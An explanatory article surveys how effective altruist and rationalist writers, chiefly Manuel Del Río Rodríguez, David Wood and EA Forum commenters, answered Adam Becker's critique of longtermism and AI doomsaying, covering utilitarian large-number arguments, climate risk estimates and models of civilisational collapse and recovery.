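# Responses to Adam Becker from AI Safety, Rationalist and Effective Altruist Writers

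## What Becker argued and who answered him

Adam Becker (born 1984) is an American science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics. His first book, *What Is Real?* (2018), covered the long argument among physicists over what quantum mechanics means. His second, *More Everything Forever* (2025), is about the future that some of Silicon Valley's richest people say they are building, in which trillions of practically immortal humans live in space, served by superintelligent AIs (AIs that far exceed humans at nearly all intellectual tasks). Becker argues that there is no good evidence this future will come and that it would be a bad goal anyway. Basic Books published the American edition on 22 April 2025, and the British edition followed on 8 May.

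In September of that year Becker reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for The Atlantic. Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill every human. In the review, titled "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", Becker concluded that the two men are earnest but wrong, and have no scientific case.

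Becker disagrees both with people who expect AI to save the world and with people who expect AI to end it. Many of them belong to a few overlapping communities, and a handful of writers in or near those communities have answered him.

### The communities Becker criticises

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and to act on them. In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a friendly review of Becker's book, the political scientist Farrell (2025) gives the usual example that money spent on dull mosquito nets may save more lives than money spent on something grander. The movement's philosophy draws heavily on utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, but many people give to the movement's charities without accepting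 the theory.

Longtermism, which developed within EA, is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it. Its best-known advocates are the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. The boldest versions rely on expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Becker cites a figure of 10^52 possible future people. If that figure is right, an action that raised the chance of their existing by one part in 10^40 would be worth 10^12 lives in expectation, a thousand times as much as saving a billion people today.

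Not every longtermist trusts such calculations, but the calculations help explain why the movement worries so much about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. Extinction risk is narrower, covering only the death of every human. A collapse that left millions of survivors who could never rebuild an industrial society would be an existential catastrophe but not an extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six.

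The rationalist community is made up of the writers and readers of LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, and related blogs. They study how to reason better, often using Bayes' theorem (a rule for revising probabilities as evidence comes in), and they were discussing AI risks long before chatbots. The community shares many members and some funders with EA.

Becker also writes about believers in the Singularity, the moment when AI systems start to improve themselves in a feedback loop and human affairs change beyond recognition. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge set out the idea, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised it in 2005. The critics Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru coined the label TESCREAL, which groups this belief with related ones as a single ideology. The letters stand for transhumanism (using technology to exceed the limits of human biology), extropianism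 (an early branch of transhumanism that favours freezing the dead and uploading minds), singularitarianism, cosmism (which looks to the settlement of the universe), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In *Book Review*, an enthusiastic piece in his newsletter, the political scientist Dave Karpf recommends *More Everything Forever* as an introduction to these ideas for readers put off by the acronym.

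Becker met some of the people he criticises. Del Río Rodríguez, one of his critics, gives the fullest account of the book's chapter on effective altruism in *More Everything Forever—a new book critique of EA*. In that chapter, Becker visits Trajan House, an Oxford building that housed several EA organisations, and interviews Ord and Anders Sandberg, a Future of Humanity Institute researcher who wears a medallion showing that he has signed up for cryonics (the freezing of corpses in the hope of later revival). Becker criticises MacAskill at length but did not interview him. He spoke to Yudkowsky, and recalls in *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!*, an interview with the newsletter writer Benjamin Riley, that Yudkowsky told him humanity should aim for everybody to live in mansions with robot servants.

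### Technology as salvation

Becker says his subjects share an "ideology of technological salvation". In a line that Farrell quotes, he summarizes it as "align the AI, avert the apocalypse, and technology will handle the rest". Aligning an AI means getting it to pursue the goals its makers intend. Becker objects that the gravest dangers people face now, including nuclear war and climate change, are fundamentally political, and that talk of existential risk tends to hide the political choices involved.

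Becker's clearest example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman said in 2023 that a really powerful superintelligence would not find climate change particularly difficult. He said one could ask it how to make cheap clean energy, how to capture carbon, and how to build the factory to do it at planetary scale. Becker answers, in a passage that Karpf reproduces, that this is a plan to ask a machine that does not exist for three wishes, and that Altman is staking the climate on it. Part of the objection would hold even if the machine existed, because perfect blueprints would not settle who pays for the plants or who gives up burning coal. A government that will not act on the engineering it already has may not act on better engineering either.

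Becker also draws on physics to argue against endless growth. Kurzweil's forecasts extend exponential trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Becker replies that such trends always stop, and that invention seems to have sped up over history partly because people remember recent inventions in far more detail than old ones. He applies the same reasoning to Jeff Bezos, who has warned that a civilisation will stagnate if it stops using more energy. *What Happens to a Power Fantasy Deferred?*, by the legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet (2026), highlights Becker's calculation that, at the present rate of growth, humanity would need the entire output of every star in the observable universe in about 3,700 years. If growth must end anyway, Bezos needs to explain how a society could be good without it. But the calculation does not show when growth will end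 or how much AI might change before then, and a limit thousands of years away offers little reassurance to someone worried about the next twenty.

### People now and people later

Becker's main objection to longtermism is that it relies on minute probabilities with very little basis, and that its conclusions fail if those probabilities are wrong. If the probability in the earlier calculation is one part in 10^45 instead of one part in 10^40, the same action is worth ten million lives in expectation instead of a trillion, which makes it a hundred times worse than saving a billion people today. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish those two probabilities, but the evidence that people alive now need help is overwhelming.

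This works well against arguments that multiply a huge population by a tiny chance. It works less well against Ord, because one in six is not a tiny chance, and anyone who believed it would have reason enough to worry about their own children. Becker therefore has to dispute the estimates themselves, and he draws on specialists to do so. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, faults surveys about AI risk for using unrepresentative samples and for leaving "artificial general intelligence" undefined. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that humanity could ever reduce existential risk to a very low level and keep it there, as the largest estimates of the future's value require.

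Becker also makes a moral objection that would apply even if the numbers were sound. He considers the plan to fill the universe with people a form of imperialism. He rejects utilitarianism, which he calls "ethical Taylorism" after Frederick Taylor, the engineer who timed factory workers with a stopwatch. And he suspects that fear of death drives much of the enthusiasm.

### Money and influence

Becker thinks these ideas deserve a book because rich and powerful people have taken them up. His chapter on effective altruism traces the movement's funding and connections. It covers the tens of millions of dollars that the foundation Open Philanthropy put into EA institutions, including Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford. It also describes how MacAskill vouched to Elon Musk for Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire whom a jury later convicted of fraud. Other examples are Carrick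 Flynn's failed run for Congress in Oregon and links to two policy research bodies, the RAND Corporation and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The chapter builds up to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Bill Gates, Yudkowsky, MacAskill and Ord all signed it.

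A list of grants and acquaintances shows access, but not whether that access changed what governments did. Farrell, who agrees with Becker, notes that the book gives only a page or so to Washington think tanks. He fills the gap partly from his own off-the-record conversations, reporting that prominent people in the Biden administration expected something like Vinge's Singularity soon. He gives this as the main reason they cut China off from the most advanced chips.

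Becker's argument doesn't require anyone to be lying, and he is milder about motives than his British publisher, whose summary of *More Everything Forever* advertises the exposure of "a cynical power grab". He told Riley that he thinks most of his subjects are true believers. He said that Yudkowsky is in good faith and that Kurzweil is deluded but not a charlatan, though he was less sure about the billionaires. He added that even if all the billionaires were hucksters, someone would still have to explain why the ideas are nonsense, because the public is drawn to a future with rockets and robots, and the billionaires did not create that appeal.

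### The replies

The direct responses to Becker's book on record are two long replies, by Manuel Del Río Rodríguez and David Wood, and a comment thread beneath Del Río Rodríguez's reply.

Del Río Rodríguez posted his response on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, while the book was new. He had been summarising the book chapter by chapter with his own commentary, and he shared his notes on the fourth chapter, "The Ethicist at the End of the Universe", because it deals most directly with effective altruism. He defends the movement even though he says he is neither a longtermist nor a utilitarian and probably not an effective altruist, and he offers the label "Uneffective Egoist" for himself. He complains that Becker leaves out most of the good the movement has done and attacks a crude utilitarianism that hardly anyone in it holds, but he grants that longtermism is a fair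 target for scrutiny.

Commenters on Del Río Rodríguez's post mostly discuss climate change and how bad a catastrophe short of extinction would be, and their opinions are divided. One is "broadly sympathetic" to many of the criticisms but disputes Thorstad's argument about long-run risk and one of Del Río Rodríguez's own claims. Most of the commenters seem to know the book only through the post, so their remarks are better evidence of forum readers' views on the issues than of their views on Becker.

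The response from Wood, a futurist who has written his own book on the Singularity and counts himself among "AI safety activists", is much angrier. *The most dangerous book about AI ever written* (Wood, 2025), posted on his blog on 30 July, covers Becker's whole book but is mostly about AI. Wood accuses Becker of knocking down weak versions of the case for concern. He says he would normally have stopped reading partway through, but he continued because the book averaged 4.29 stars from 466 ratings on Goodreads and he feared that readers were believing it. Yet he gives "three cheers" to Becker's portrait of technology leaders who overrate their own judgement and think colonies on other planets will be easy. He also shares Becker's alarm about the climate and some of his distaste for longtermism.

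Neither writer defends all the views that the book attacks, and neither speaks for an organisation that it criticises. Both complain that Becker is vague about what he wants instead. Wood finds little alternative worldview in the book beyond "very empty generalities", and Del Río Rodríguez says that Becker wants the movement to serve a better political goal but never specifies it. Farrell, who admires the book, takes its positive message to be that people who accept physical limits can see more clearly which political choices are open to them, but this is an attitude to politics rather than the programme that Wood and Del Río Rodríguez were asking for.

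Wood and Del Río Rodríguez were both writing about the book. Wood posted before the Atlantic review appeared, and Del Río Rodríguez discusses only the fourth chapter, so neither answers Becker's case against Yudkowsky and Soares. No reply to Becker is known from Yudkowsky, Soares or Scott Alexander, the most widely read rationalist blogger, though a remark in a podcast or comment thread could easily have gone unnoticed.

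A great deal of older writing defends effective altruism and longtermism against similar charges. Del Río Rodríguez relies on it and declines to go through the familiar objections one by one because, he says, other posts have answered them "time and again". Those posts answered other critics, however, and may not have addressed some of Becker's arguments, such as the one based on the energy of the stars.

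## The charge that Becker misdescribes effective altruism

Del Río Rodríguez's main complaint is that Becker's fourth chapter gives a false picture of effective altruism. He objects to the chapter's omissions and its treatment of utilitarianism, and to Becker's politics and his speculation about motives.

Del Río Rodríguez is an unusual defender of the movement. His EA Forum profile says he teaches English to adults in Noia, a town in north-western Spain. In an older comment there, he says that by instinct he is probably "a very Kantian deontologist", meaning someone who thinks certain acts are wrong however much good they would do. So he is defending neither his employer nor his own moral theory. He also has no special knowledge of what the movement's members believe, and he sometimes says he is guessing when he describes their views.

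### Malaria nets and personal giving

In a passage that Karpf quotes, Becker ridicules longtermists for concluding that money spent on AI safety does trillions of times as much good as money spent fighting malaria. Del Río Rodríguez objects that readers of the chapter would learn little about how much effective altruists have raised for malaria nets and direct cash transfers to poor people, or how much of their own money they give. He adds that MacAskill and Ord donate up to 50 and 30 per cent of their incomes respectively, which is rare among moral philosophers, and that leaving this out "feels cheap".

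Leaving out the movement's spending on malaria nets does not weaken Becker's argument against longtermism. If the probabilities behind longtermism have no basis, that spending does not justify them. Becker's example even assumes that preventing malaria is an excellent use of money, which effective altruists were arguing long before most of them talked about AI. But the chapter also portrays the movement, describing a manor house, a disgraced billionaire and a failed congressional campaign. Readers who learn about the manor house but not the nets will misjudge what the movement does with its money, and they may think MacAskill enjoys the company of the rich more than he cares about the poor.

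There is also some evidence that effective altruists do not spend money as Becker's example would suggest. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan says that large funders such as Open Philanthropy take a "portfolio" approach, paying for work that helps people now as well as work meant to help future people. Brennan's reason is that the easiest opportunities in any one field run out, so funders do better to take the easiest ones in many fields. Brennan was answering Émile Torres and wrote before Becker's book came out, but the point applies to Becker too.

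That is sensible if AI safety is two or ten times as cost-effective as malaria nets. If it were trillions of times as cost-effective, AI safety's opportunities would have to get worse extremely quickly before nets became the better purchase. A funder who keeps buying nets either does not believe the larger figure or does not act on it. Becker therefore exaggerates how much such calculations determine the movement's spending, but the funders' behaviour also suggests they share some of his distrust of the calculations.

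### Rules and the Bankman-Fried case

In attacking utilitarianism, Becker cites Omelas, the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. He also compares the idea that ends justify means with the thinking of Lenin and Mao. In the podcast interview *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, he told Hendrix (2025) that his subjects have a "will to quantify" and suspect that whatever they cannot measure does not matter. He said he was not surprised to see people use "a branch of utilitarian ethics" to justify this.

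Del Río Rodríguez replies that refuting utilitarianism by attacking its naive form shows "ignorance or bad faith". He says that most utilitarians, and he guesses almost all effective altruists, have utilitarian reasons for thinking that people should nearly always obey rules and social norms and should cultivate honesty. Someone tempted to commit fraud for charity has to consider the chance of getting caught, the damage to everyone's trust, and how easily people persuade themselves that their own case is special. Over a lifetime, a firm habit of honesty will probably do more good than deciding each case on its merits. Brennan applies the same reasoning to an extreme case, arguing that a person who concludes that a genocide is justified is far more likely to be mistaken than right.

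This is a fair correction to the comparison with Lenin and Mao, but a weaker answer on Sam Bankman-Fried, whom Del Río Rodríguez mentions only when summarising the chapter. According to *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an earlier critique in the journal Radical Philosophy, MacAskill had known Bankman-Fried since 2012 and had advised him, then an undergraduate, to "earn to give", meaning to take a well-paid job and donate the proceeds. MacAskill later advised the charitable fund of Bankman-Fried's company, FTX. The fund committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, MacAskill's main organisation, and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he also advised.

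Brennan answers that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud and that every large movement contains some people who do evil things. This addresses the accusation that the movement approves of fraud, but not the accusation that one of its leaders misjudged a benefactor whose money was supporting his own organisations. The defence of rules is also weak here, because a person who thinks rules hold "almost always" still has to decide when they don't, and an overconfident person will decide badly. None of this shows that utilitarianism caused the crime, since plenty of people defraud their customers without following any moral theory.

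### Large numbers and Pascal's mugging

Becker's objection to large numbers applies even when nobody breaks a rule. Belshaw, in *Population ethics*, quotes a philosopher's essay that compares saving a million lives today with cutting the probability of premature human extinction by 0.0001 per cent. If extinction would prevent at least 8 trillion lives, the reduction is worth at least 8 million lives in expectation, so a utilitarian should choose it and let the million die. An honest utilitarian who never harms anyone would make the same choice, because it only involves deciding whom to help.

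The philosopher adds that a utilitarian should even kill a million people for the same reduction, provided the killing had no other adverse effects. Defenders of rules can reply that it always would. But those effects are finite, so a sufficiently large future would outweigh them too.

Del Río Rodríguez concedes a good deal on this subject. Like Becker, he firmly rejects Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of a vast payoff dictates what someone should do. The name comes from a story in which an unarmed mugger promises an enormous reward to anyone who hands over a wallet. A victim who thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the mugger is honest should refuse a reward worth a million wallets. But if the mugger raises the offer to a trillion wallets, the expected return becomes a thousand wallets for one, and someone who simply maximises expected value has to hand over the wallet.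 Del Río Rodríguez thinks utilitarians can hardly avoid this once they put numbers, which he calls "bullshit probabilities", on their uncertainty.

He then argues that other moral theories have trouble with large numbers too. Most people think it wrong to kill one person to save five, he says, but they may hesitate if the number saved is 50, 100 or 100,000, and almost anyone will agree to the killing at some point. He is probably right, but this doesn't make everyone vulnerable to the mugger. A person might kill one if that were certain to save 100,000 and still refuse to kill for a one-in-10^40 chance of saving 10^52. The mugging works only on someone who also accepts that a big enough payoff can make up for any improbability.

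Utilitarians could reject that assumption and keep the rest of their theory, though it is hard to find a good replacement. If the new rule were to ignore every risk below one in a million, for example, a factory owner could split one serious danger into thousands of separate dangers, each below the limit, and the rule would ignore them all. Brennan says philosophers in these communities generally regard Pascal's mugging as an unwelcome paradox and are trying to resolve it. Brennan also points out that people who worry about AI usually expect it to become extremely powerful before 2100, so they have not reorganised their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance.

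In practice, many effective altruists stop following an argument when its conclusions get too strange, which they call "getting off the crazy train". One person accepts the argument about AI but denies that a larger population of worse-off people could be better than a smaller, happier one. Another works on preventing pandemics and gives a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets. Brennan admits that it is hard to find a principled place to stop, and that everyone "shifts uncomfortably" when asked how they chose theirs. This is healthier than obeying Pascal's mugger, but it supports Becker's suspicion that the calculations are less rigorous than they look, since the people who use them also decide by feel when to stop following them.

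Becker also rejects the "total view", on which a population is better the more well-being it contains in total. This view leads to what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members flourish. Del Río Rodríguez calls the whole subject "a bit of a dead end", partly because societies cannot control how many people are born. But longtermists can't dismiss it as easily, because preventing extinction would affect the number of future people more than any family policy could, and how much that matters depends heavily on whether it is good for additional happy people to exist.

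### Fear of death

Del Río Rodríguez reports that Becker ends the chapter by saying that a fear of death ultimately drives effective altruists, as it drives rationalists, and lies behind their dream of filling the universe with people. Del Río Rodríguez calls this "psychologizing" and finds the chapter only a little less ad hominem than the one on the rationalists. He does not argue the point further.

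Becker has been fairly open about this habit. He told Riley that he is "playing psychoanalyst to this community" and that it will probably get him into trouble. In that interview he emphasised fear of the unknown and of the future, and a discomfort with ambiguity that he thinks most people share. He also said he had a lot in common with the people he was describing. As a schoolboy who found most subjects easy, he had decided that French was less important because he was not as good at it.

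Fear of death is a plausible motive for Sandberg, with his cryonics medallion, and for Kurzweil, whose philosophy Becker traces, as Karpf recounts, to his father's early death. It is much less plausible for someone who gives a third of their income to protect strangers from malaria. Humanity's survival for another million years also wouldn't be much comfort to a person afraid of dying, unless they expected technology to keep them alive to see it. Even if Becker is right about the motive, that would not show that the beliefs are false, because a belief that comes from fear can still be true. He needs his arguments about probabilities and exponential growth to show that, and those arguments would work equally well if his subjects did not fear death.

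### Whether the critique is merely leftist

Del Río Rodríguez thinks Becker is essentially making "the usual, leftist critique". On this reading, Becker wants effective altruists to keep away from billionaires, stop speculating about the distant future, give up "soulless" number-crunching and work on changing the system. Del Río Rodríguez calls this framework legitimate but "deeply, incorrigibly wrong and sectarian".

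The label is accurate enough. Hendrix quotes a line from the end of Becker's book describing "eliminating billionaires" as an investment in political stability, and in the interview Becker complained that the Democratic Party is too comfortable with billionaires and big business. These remarks also weaken the criticism that Becker never specifies what he wants. Eliminating billionaires is a specific goal, although it doesn't help someone decide where to donate a thousand pounds.

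But a critic's politics don't determine whether his claims are true. A conservative could also ask whether the estimates of existential risk have good evidence behind them. One commenter under the post was sympathetic to many of Becker's criticisms "despite not being very left-leaning".

Del Río Rodríguez answers such critics with a remark by the physicist Richard Feynman, who said that mathematicians are not slaves to physics and that physicists who want different mathematics should work it out themselves. In the same way, people who want a movement for political change can start one. This is a good reply to anyone who wishes effective altruists had different interests. It is less convincing against Becker, because he objects to the movement's influence on governments and very rich donors, and that influence affects people who never joined.

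Effective altruists also tell other people how to give. Mounk's interview with MacAskill includes the objection that some donors give out of religious faith or love for their home town. Telling them that malaria nets would achieve more assumes that they share the movement's aims. Other people may question the movement's priorities just as effective altruists question theirs.

At the end of his post, Del Río Rodríguez describes the dispute as a clash between "truth-oriented" moral philosophy and frameworks that are more political and more concerned with the present. He sides with the philosophers because he wants people to be free to explore uncomfortable ideas. The contrast is unfair to Becker, because many of his complaints are that his subjects believe false things.

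### The TESCREAL grouping

Del Río Rodríguez also describes the book as essentially a critical summary of TESCREAL, Torres and Gebru's label for the group of beliefs. Brennan's essay is about this label, which Brennan finds useful for identifying assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. For example, Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in voting and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

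Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle other galaxies.

Becker seems to make little use of the acronym. It does not come up in his interviews with Hendrix and Riley, and Karpf thought the book suitable for readers put off by it. But Becker does sometimes group people in the way Brennan criticises. When Hendrix asked him about figures including Musk, Peter Thiel and the anti-democratic blogger Curtis Yarvin, Becker replied that they expect a superintelligent AI to take humanity to "an interstellar paradise", and connected this belief with eugenics and authoritarian politics. Very little of that describes someone who gives to malaria charities, or even Ord. Elsewhere he is more careful, as when he told Riley that some of the billionaires are more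 sincere than others.

Brennan's harshest criticism is directed at Torres and does not apply to Becker. Torres has called for ending economic growth and slowing or halting technological innovation. Brennan replies that premature babies in intensive care would die without the technology Torres wants to give up. Becker argues only that growth must end eventually, and he told Hendrix that he would welcome more clean energy and better ways of removing carbon from the air.

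Brennan thinks the dispute with Torres over priorities is about facts, because someone who believes AI could cause human extinction within 30 years will worry most about AI, while someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it," Brennan writes. Becker does have a philosophical objection, since he would oppose filling the universe with people even if the longtermists' numbers were right. But much of his disagreement with Ord over which dangers deserve attention now is about how likely each disaster is and how bad it would be.

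## Climate change, extinction and the long-run numbers

Ord's overall figure of one in six combines estimates for particular dangers. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change over the next century at about 1 in 1,000, the same as his figure for nuclear war. He gave 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for AI whose goals conflict with human ones. By his estimates, AI is a hundred times as likely as climate change to cause an existential catastrophe. Becker thinks Ord and MacAskill badly underrate the danger of climate change, and Del Río Rodríguez describes this as Becker's main quarrel with them.

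### What climate scientists believe

Becker writes that Ord and MacAskill are "out of step with the scientific mainstream opinion" on what extreme climate change would do to civilisation. He attributes this to their failure to imagine how warming could combine with other dangers and to their not listening to experts, including some they had contacted themselves.

David Mathers, a forum user, found this puzzling because he thought Ord and MacAskill saw themselves as relying on the published literature. A commenter who had the book looked up Becker's notes. One leads to a philosopher's review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which the commenter thought might be a mistake. Another leads to an article by Torres, who reported contacting "a number of leading researchers". The commenter said Torres had cherry-picked them. Torres was certainly not a neutral reporter. Freethought Blogs'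 *Longtermists are an existential risk* (2022) reproduces a passage in which Torres accuses MacAskill of an "insouciant attitude about climate change". Del Río Rodríguez adds that Becker relies mostly on two scientists, Luke Kemp and Andrew Watson. From a quick glance at their work, he guessed that they study collapse and emphasise worst cases.

This is a good objection to the word "mainstream", because two scientists and a hostile article cannot show what most of the scientists' colleagues think. But Becker also says that Ord and MacAskill ignored experts they had consulted, and he would need only testimony from those experts to support that claim.

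The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, describes unlikely but severe physical outcomes, such as the collapse of ice sheets, but gives no probability that they would end civilisation or kill everyone. Its 2022 report on cutting emissions found that world GDP at least doubles between 2020 and 2050 in every pathway it assessed, though those projections generally leave out the damage from warming. A commenter cited a bleaker 2023 estimate, by Richards and colleagues, that about six billion people would starve to death by 2100 if the world warmed by 8 to 12°C or more. That would still leave billions of people alive, and the commenter thought the estimate far too high, mainly because it assumes that the area of cropland stays the same.

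The same commenter guessed that Ord's 1 in 1,000 was much higher than the typical expert's estimate of the chance that climate change causes human extinction. Mathers warned against the comparison, because Ord was estimating existential risk, which also covers a collapse without recovery. The distinction matters for Becker too. Suppose a scientist gives climate change a 10 per cent chance of destroying industrial civilisation this century, and gives the survivors a 99 per cent chance of eventually rebuilding it. That scientist is very alarmed, but puts the risk of a permanent collapse at 1 in 1,000, the same as Ord's figure. To show that Ord disagrees with the experts, Becker needs experts who fear a collapse and also doubt that humanity would recover from it.

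Ord is optimistic partly because, he argues, many coastal areas would never become too hot and humid for people to survive without air conditioning, even with 20°C of warming. Arepo (2025) quotes this passage in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* and finds it hard to believe that people in such a world would have a realistic chance of settling other stars. Ord's observation is a reason to expect survivors, but it doesn't show that they could rebuild.

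Another commenter, who had talked to people at the IPCC, suspected a double standard in the belief that climate experts worry much less about existential risk from climate change than AI experts do about risk from AI. When asked what the IPCC people had said, the commenter replied that they thought the world economy would probably shrink in the medium term unless emissions fell soon. That would be very bad, but far short of an existential catastrophe. The commenter's stronger point was that nobody seems to have surveyed climate scientists about the chance of doom, as people have surveyed AI researchers. Becker could hardly rely on such a survey, though, since he uses Mitchell's criticisms to dismiss the AI surveys.

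Del Río Rodríguez, who calls himself an "ignoramus" on climate, argues that someone as sceptical as Becker of predictions about the remote future should also be somewhat sceptical of predictions about a complex system over the next century. This is reasonable for predictions that societies will collapse, because that depends on how governments and farmers respond. The argument is weaker against temperature predictions, which scientists can test against measurements.

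Becker's own philosophical ally, Thorstad, may disagree with him here. Mathers recalled Thorstad complaining that Ord's estimate for climate change was far too high.

### Whether a collapse could matter as much as extinction

Becker's second complaint doesn't depend on climate science. He says that once longtermists have called a threat existential, it is "impossible to outweigh it" with any lesser threat in the present. The idea comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who claimed that the difference between a disaster that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between the first disaster and no disaster. Del Río Rodríguez, who disagrees with Becker about much else, says in his post that anyone who takes existential risk seriously must think it much worse than any harm short of extinction.

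A commenter replied that this does not follow and wished effective altruists would stop claiming it. The commenter judges a disaster by how much it lowers humanity's chance of reaching a good long-term future. By this measure, a disaster that halves the chance is half as bad as extinction, which reduces it to zero.

The commenter then tries to quantify this. Humanity entered a dangerous period in 1945, with the first nuclear weapons, and might leave it after about 160 years by establishing settlements that can survive without Earth. Half of that time has passed. If the chance of a civilisation-wrecking catastrophe is 0.001 a year, the chance of getting through the remaining 80 years without one is 0.999 to the power of 80, or about 92 per cent.

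A civilisation that had to start again would have to go through the whole 160-year period of danger, and it would take longer because its predecessor would have used up the most accessible resources. The commenter thinks it would have at most a tenth of the fossil-fuel energy available the first time, along with less uranium and fertiliser. It would be in danger for 320 years if it developed at half our speed, or 1,600 years at a tenth of our speed.

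| Situation | Years of danger ahead | Chance of getting through | Loss compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 80 | 92% | none |
| After one collapse, at half speed | 320 | 73% | 21% |
| After one collapse, at a tenth of the speed | 1,600 | 20% | 78% |
| After two collapses, halving the speed each time | 640 | 53% | 43% |

A single collapse would therefore reduce humanity's present prospects by between a fifth and four fifths. The commenter gives a slightly lower range, 15 to 75 per cent, by comparing the results with humanity's 85 per cent chance in 1945. Today's 92 per cent is the right comparison for people deciding what to do now.

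A more important problem is that the calculation gives each civilisation only one attempt. The commenter's stated goal is to get through at least one dangerous period safely, so a civilisation that collapses and recovers gets another try. If people always recover and each civilisation develops at half the speed of the one before, humanity's chance of eventual success, counting all later attempts, is about 99 per cent today and 91 per cent after one collapse. The collapse then reduces its prospects by only 8 per cent instead of 21. If each civilisation develops at a tenth of the speed, the loss stays close to 78 per cent, because a third civilisation would have almost no chance. The result therefore depends mostly on how much harder it is to industrialise a second time, which nobody has ever had to do.

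The commenter admitted that the numbers were rough and hoped to write a post about them. In October 2025 Arepo, quite possibly the same commenter, published *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, which uses the same model and does not appear to be a reply to Becker. The title refers to a civilisation that lives on the apples of a very tall tree. Each generation builds longer ladders, but if the civilisation falls, its successors start with short ladders and no apples on the lower branches.

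Arepo openly states where the inputs come from. One estimate of the length of the dangerous period is double Elon Musk's estimate of the time needed to build a Mars colony, and another comes from asking five effective altruists. The highest figure for annual risk, 1.6 per cent, starts from John F. Kennedy's remark that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even, and adds guesses about two other near misses. Depending on the inputs chosen, the chance of success from today ranges from about 1 per cent to 96 per cent.

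Some longtermists think recovery would be easier than this, because survivors could use the metal and machinery in the ruins. Arepo answers that much of the metal would corrode within a few centuries, and that some more would be lost each time it was recycled. Michael Dickens, commenting on the essay, objected that the story of the apple tree shows only that rebuilding the ladders would be hard, and that a civilisation that had rebuilt them would be back where it started. Arepo accepted this as a good point about the story. The model itself also requires that scarcity would keep slowing people down after they had regained modern technology.

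Dickens also doubted that the model makes collapse nearly as important as extinction. Ord's figures support him. An annual collapse risk of 0.001 adds up to about 10 per cent over a century. If a collapse is between 8 and 78 per cent as bad as extinction, that is equivalent to an extinction risk of between 1 and 7 per cent from all causes of collapse combined, while Ord puts the risk from AI alone at 10 per cent. The original commenter thought it "at least defensible" to say that extreme climate change is ten times as likely as an AI that kills everyone. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 1 per cent could say so, but on Ord's figure extreme climate change would have to be certain.

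Del Río Rodríguez replied that he had meant only that extinction is worse, other things being equal, because so many future lives depend on avoiding it. He called the commenter's argument very good but highly speculative about both recovery and extreme climate change. The commenter answered that human extinction by AI is entirely speculative, whereas extreme warming would follow if scientists had mismeasured a couple of parameters.

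Becker is therefore wrong that longtermists can never let a lesser catastrophe outweigh an existential one. A likely collapse can outweigh an unlikely extinction, even for someone who cares only about the distant future. But he is right about harms that don't affect the distant future. In the commenter's model, a famine that killed ten million people without changing humanity's prospects would not count at all. The model brings longtermists closer to Becker's priorities, but it does so by counting the collapse of civilisation mainly as a delay in settling space, which he would hardly accept as the reason to prevent a collapse.

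### Whether the danger can pass

All this assumes the "time of perils" hypothesis, that existential risk is unusually high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives. Longtermists need something like it, because otherwise preventing a catastrophe this century achieves little. If the risk is one in six in every century, humanity can expect to survive about five more centuries, and removing this century's risk entirely would raise that to six. But if the risk disappears after this century and civilisation then lasts a billion years, removing this century's risk adds about 1.7 million centuries to humanity's expected future.

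Thorstad, whose argument Becker uses, says that surviving for a billion years would require an average annual risk of no more than about one in a billion. Even then, the chance of lasting that long is only 37 per cent. At an annual risk of one in a million, it is effectively zero. He finds a risk as low as one in a billion implausible, and thinks it even less plausible that anyone could know about it so far in advance. He doubts that treaties or a world government could make the risk that low. He says most outsiders would find it "gag-inducingly counterintuitive" to hope that superintelligent systems will foresee and prevent nearly every future danger.

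Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, says that longtermists base their calculations on the total risk over all time, when they should look at the risk in each period. He says they also ignore the dangers that would remain after they dealt with one, and neglect changes in population. If people go on having fewer children as they get richer, the future may contain far fewer people than its resources could support.

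The commenter who proposed the recovery model thought Thorstad was wrong about long-run risk. In the comment's example, two settlements on different planets each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying out in any year. If their fates are independent, the chance that both die out in the same year is 1 in 10 billion, ten times lower than Thorstad's threshold. With *n* settlements the chance is 10 to the power −5*n*, so a third would reduce it to 1 in a million billion. The comment misprints this formula, but its figure for two settlements is right. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, an earlier reply to Thorstad, makes a similar comparison with other species, which are more likely to survive if they are widely distributed.

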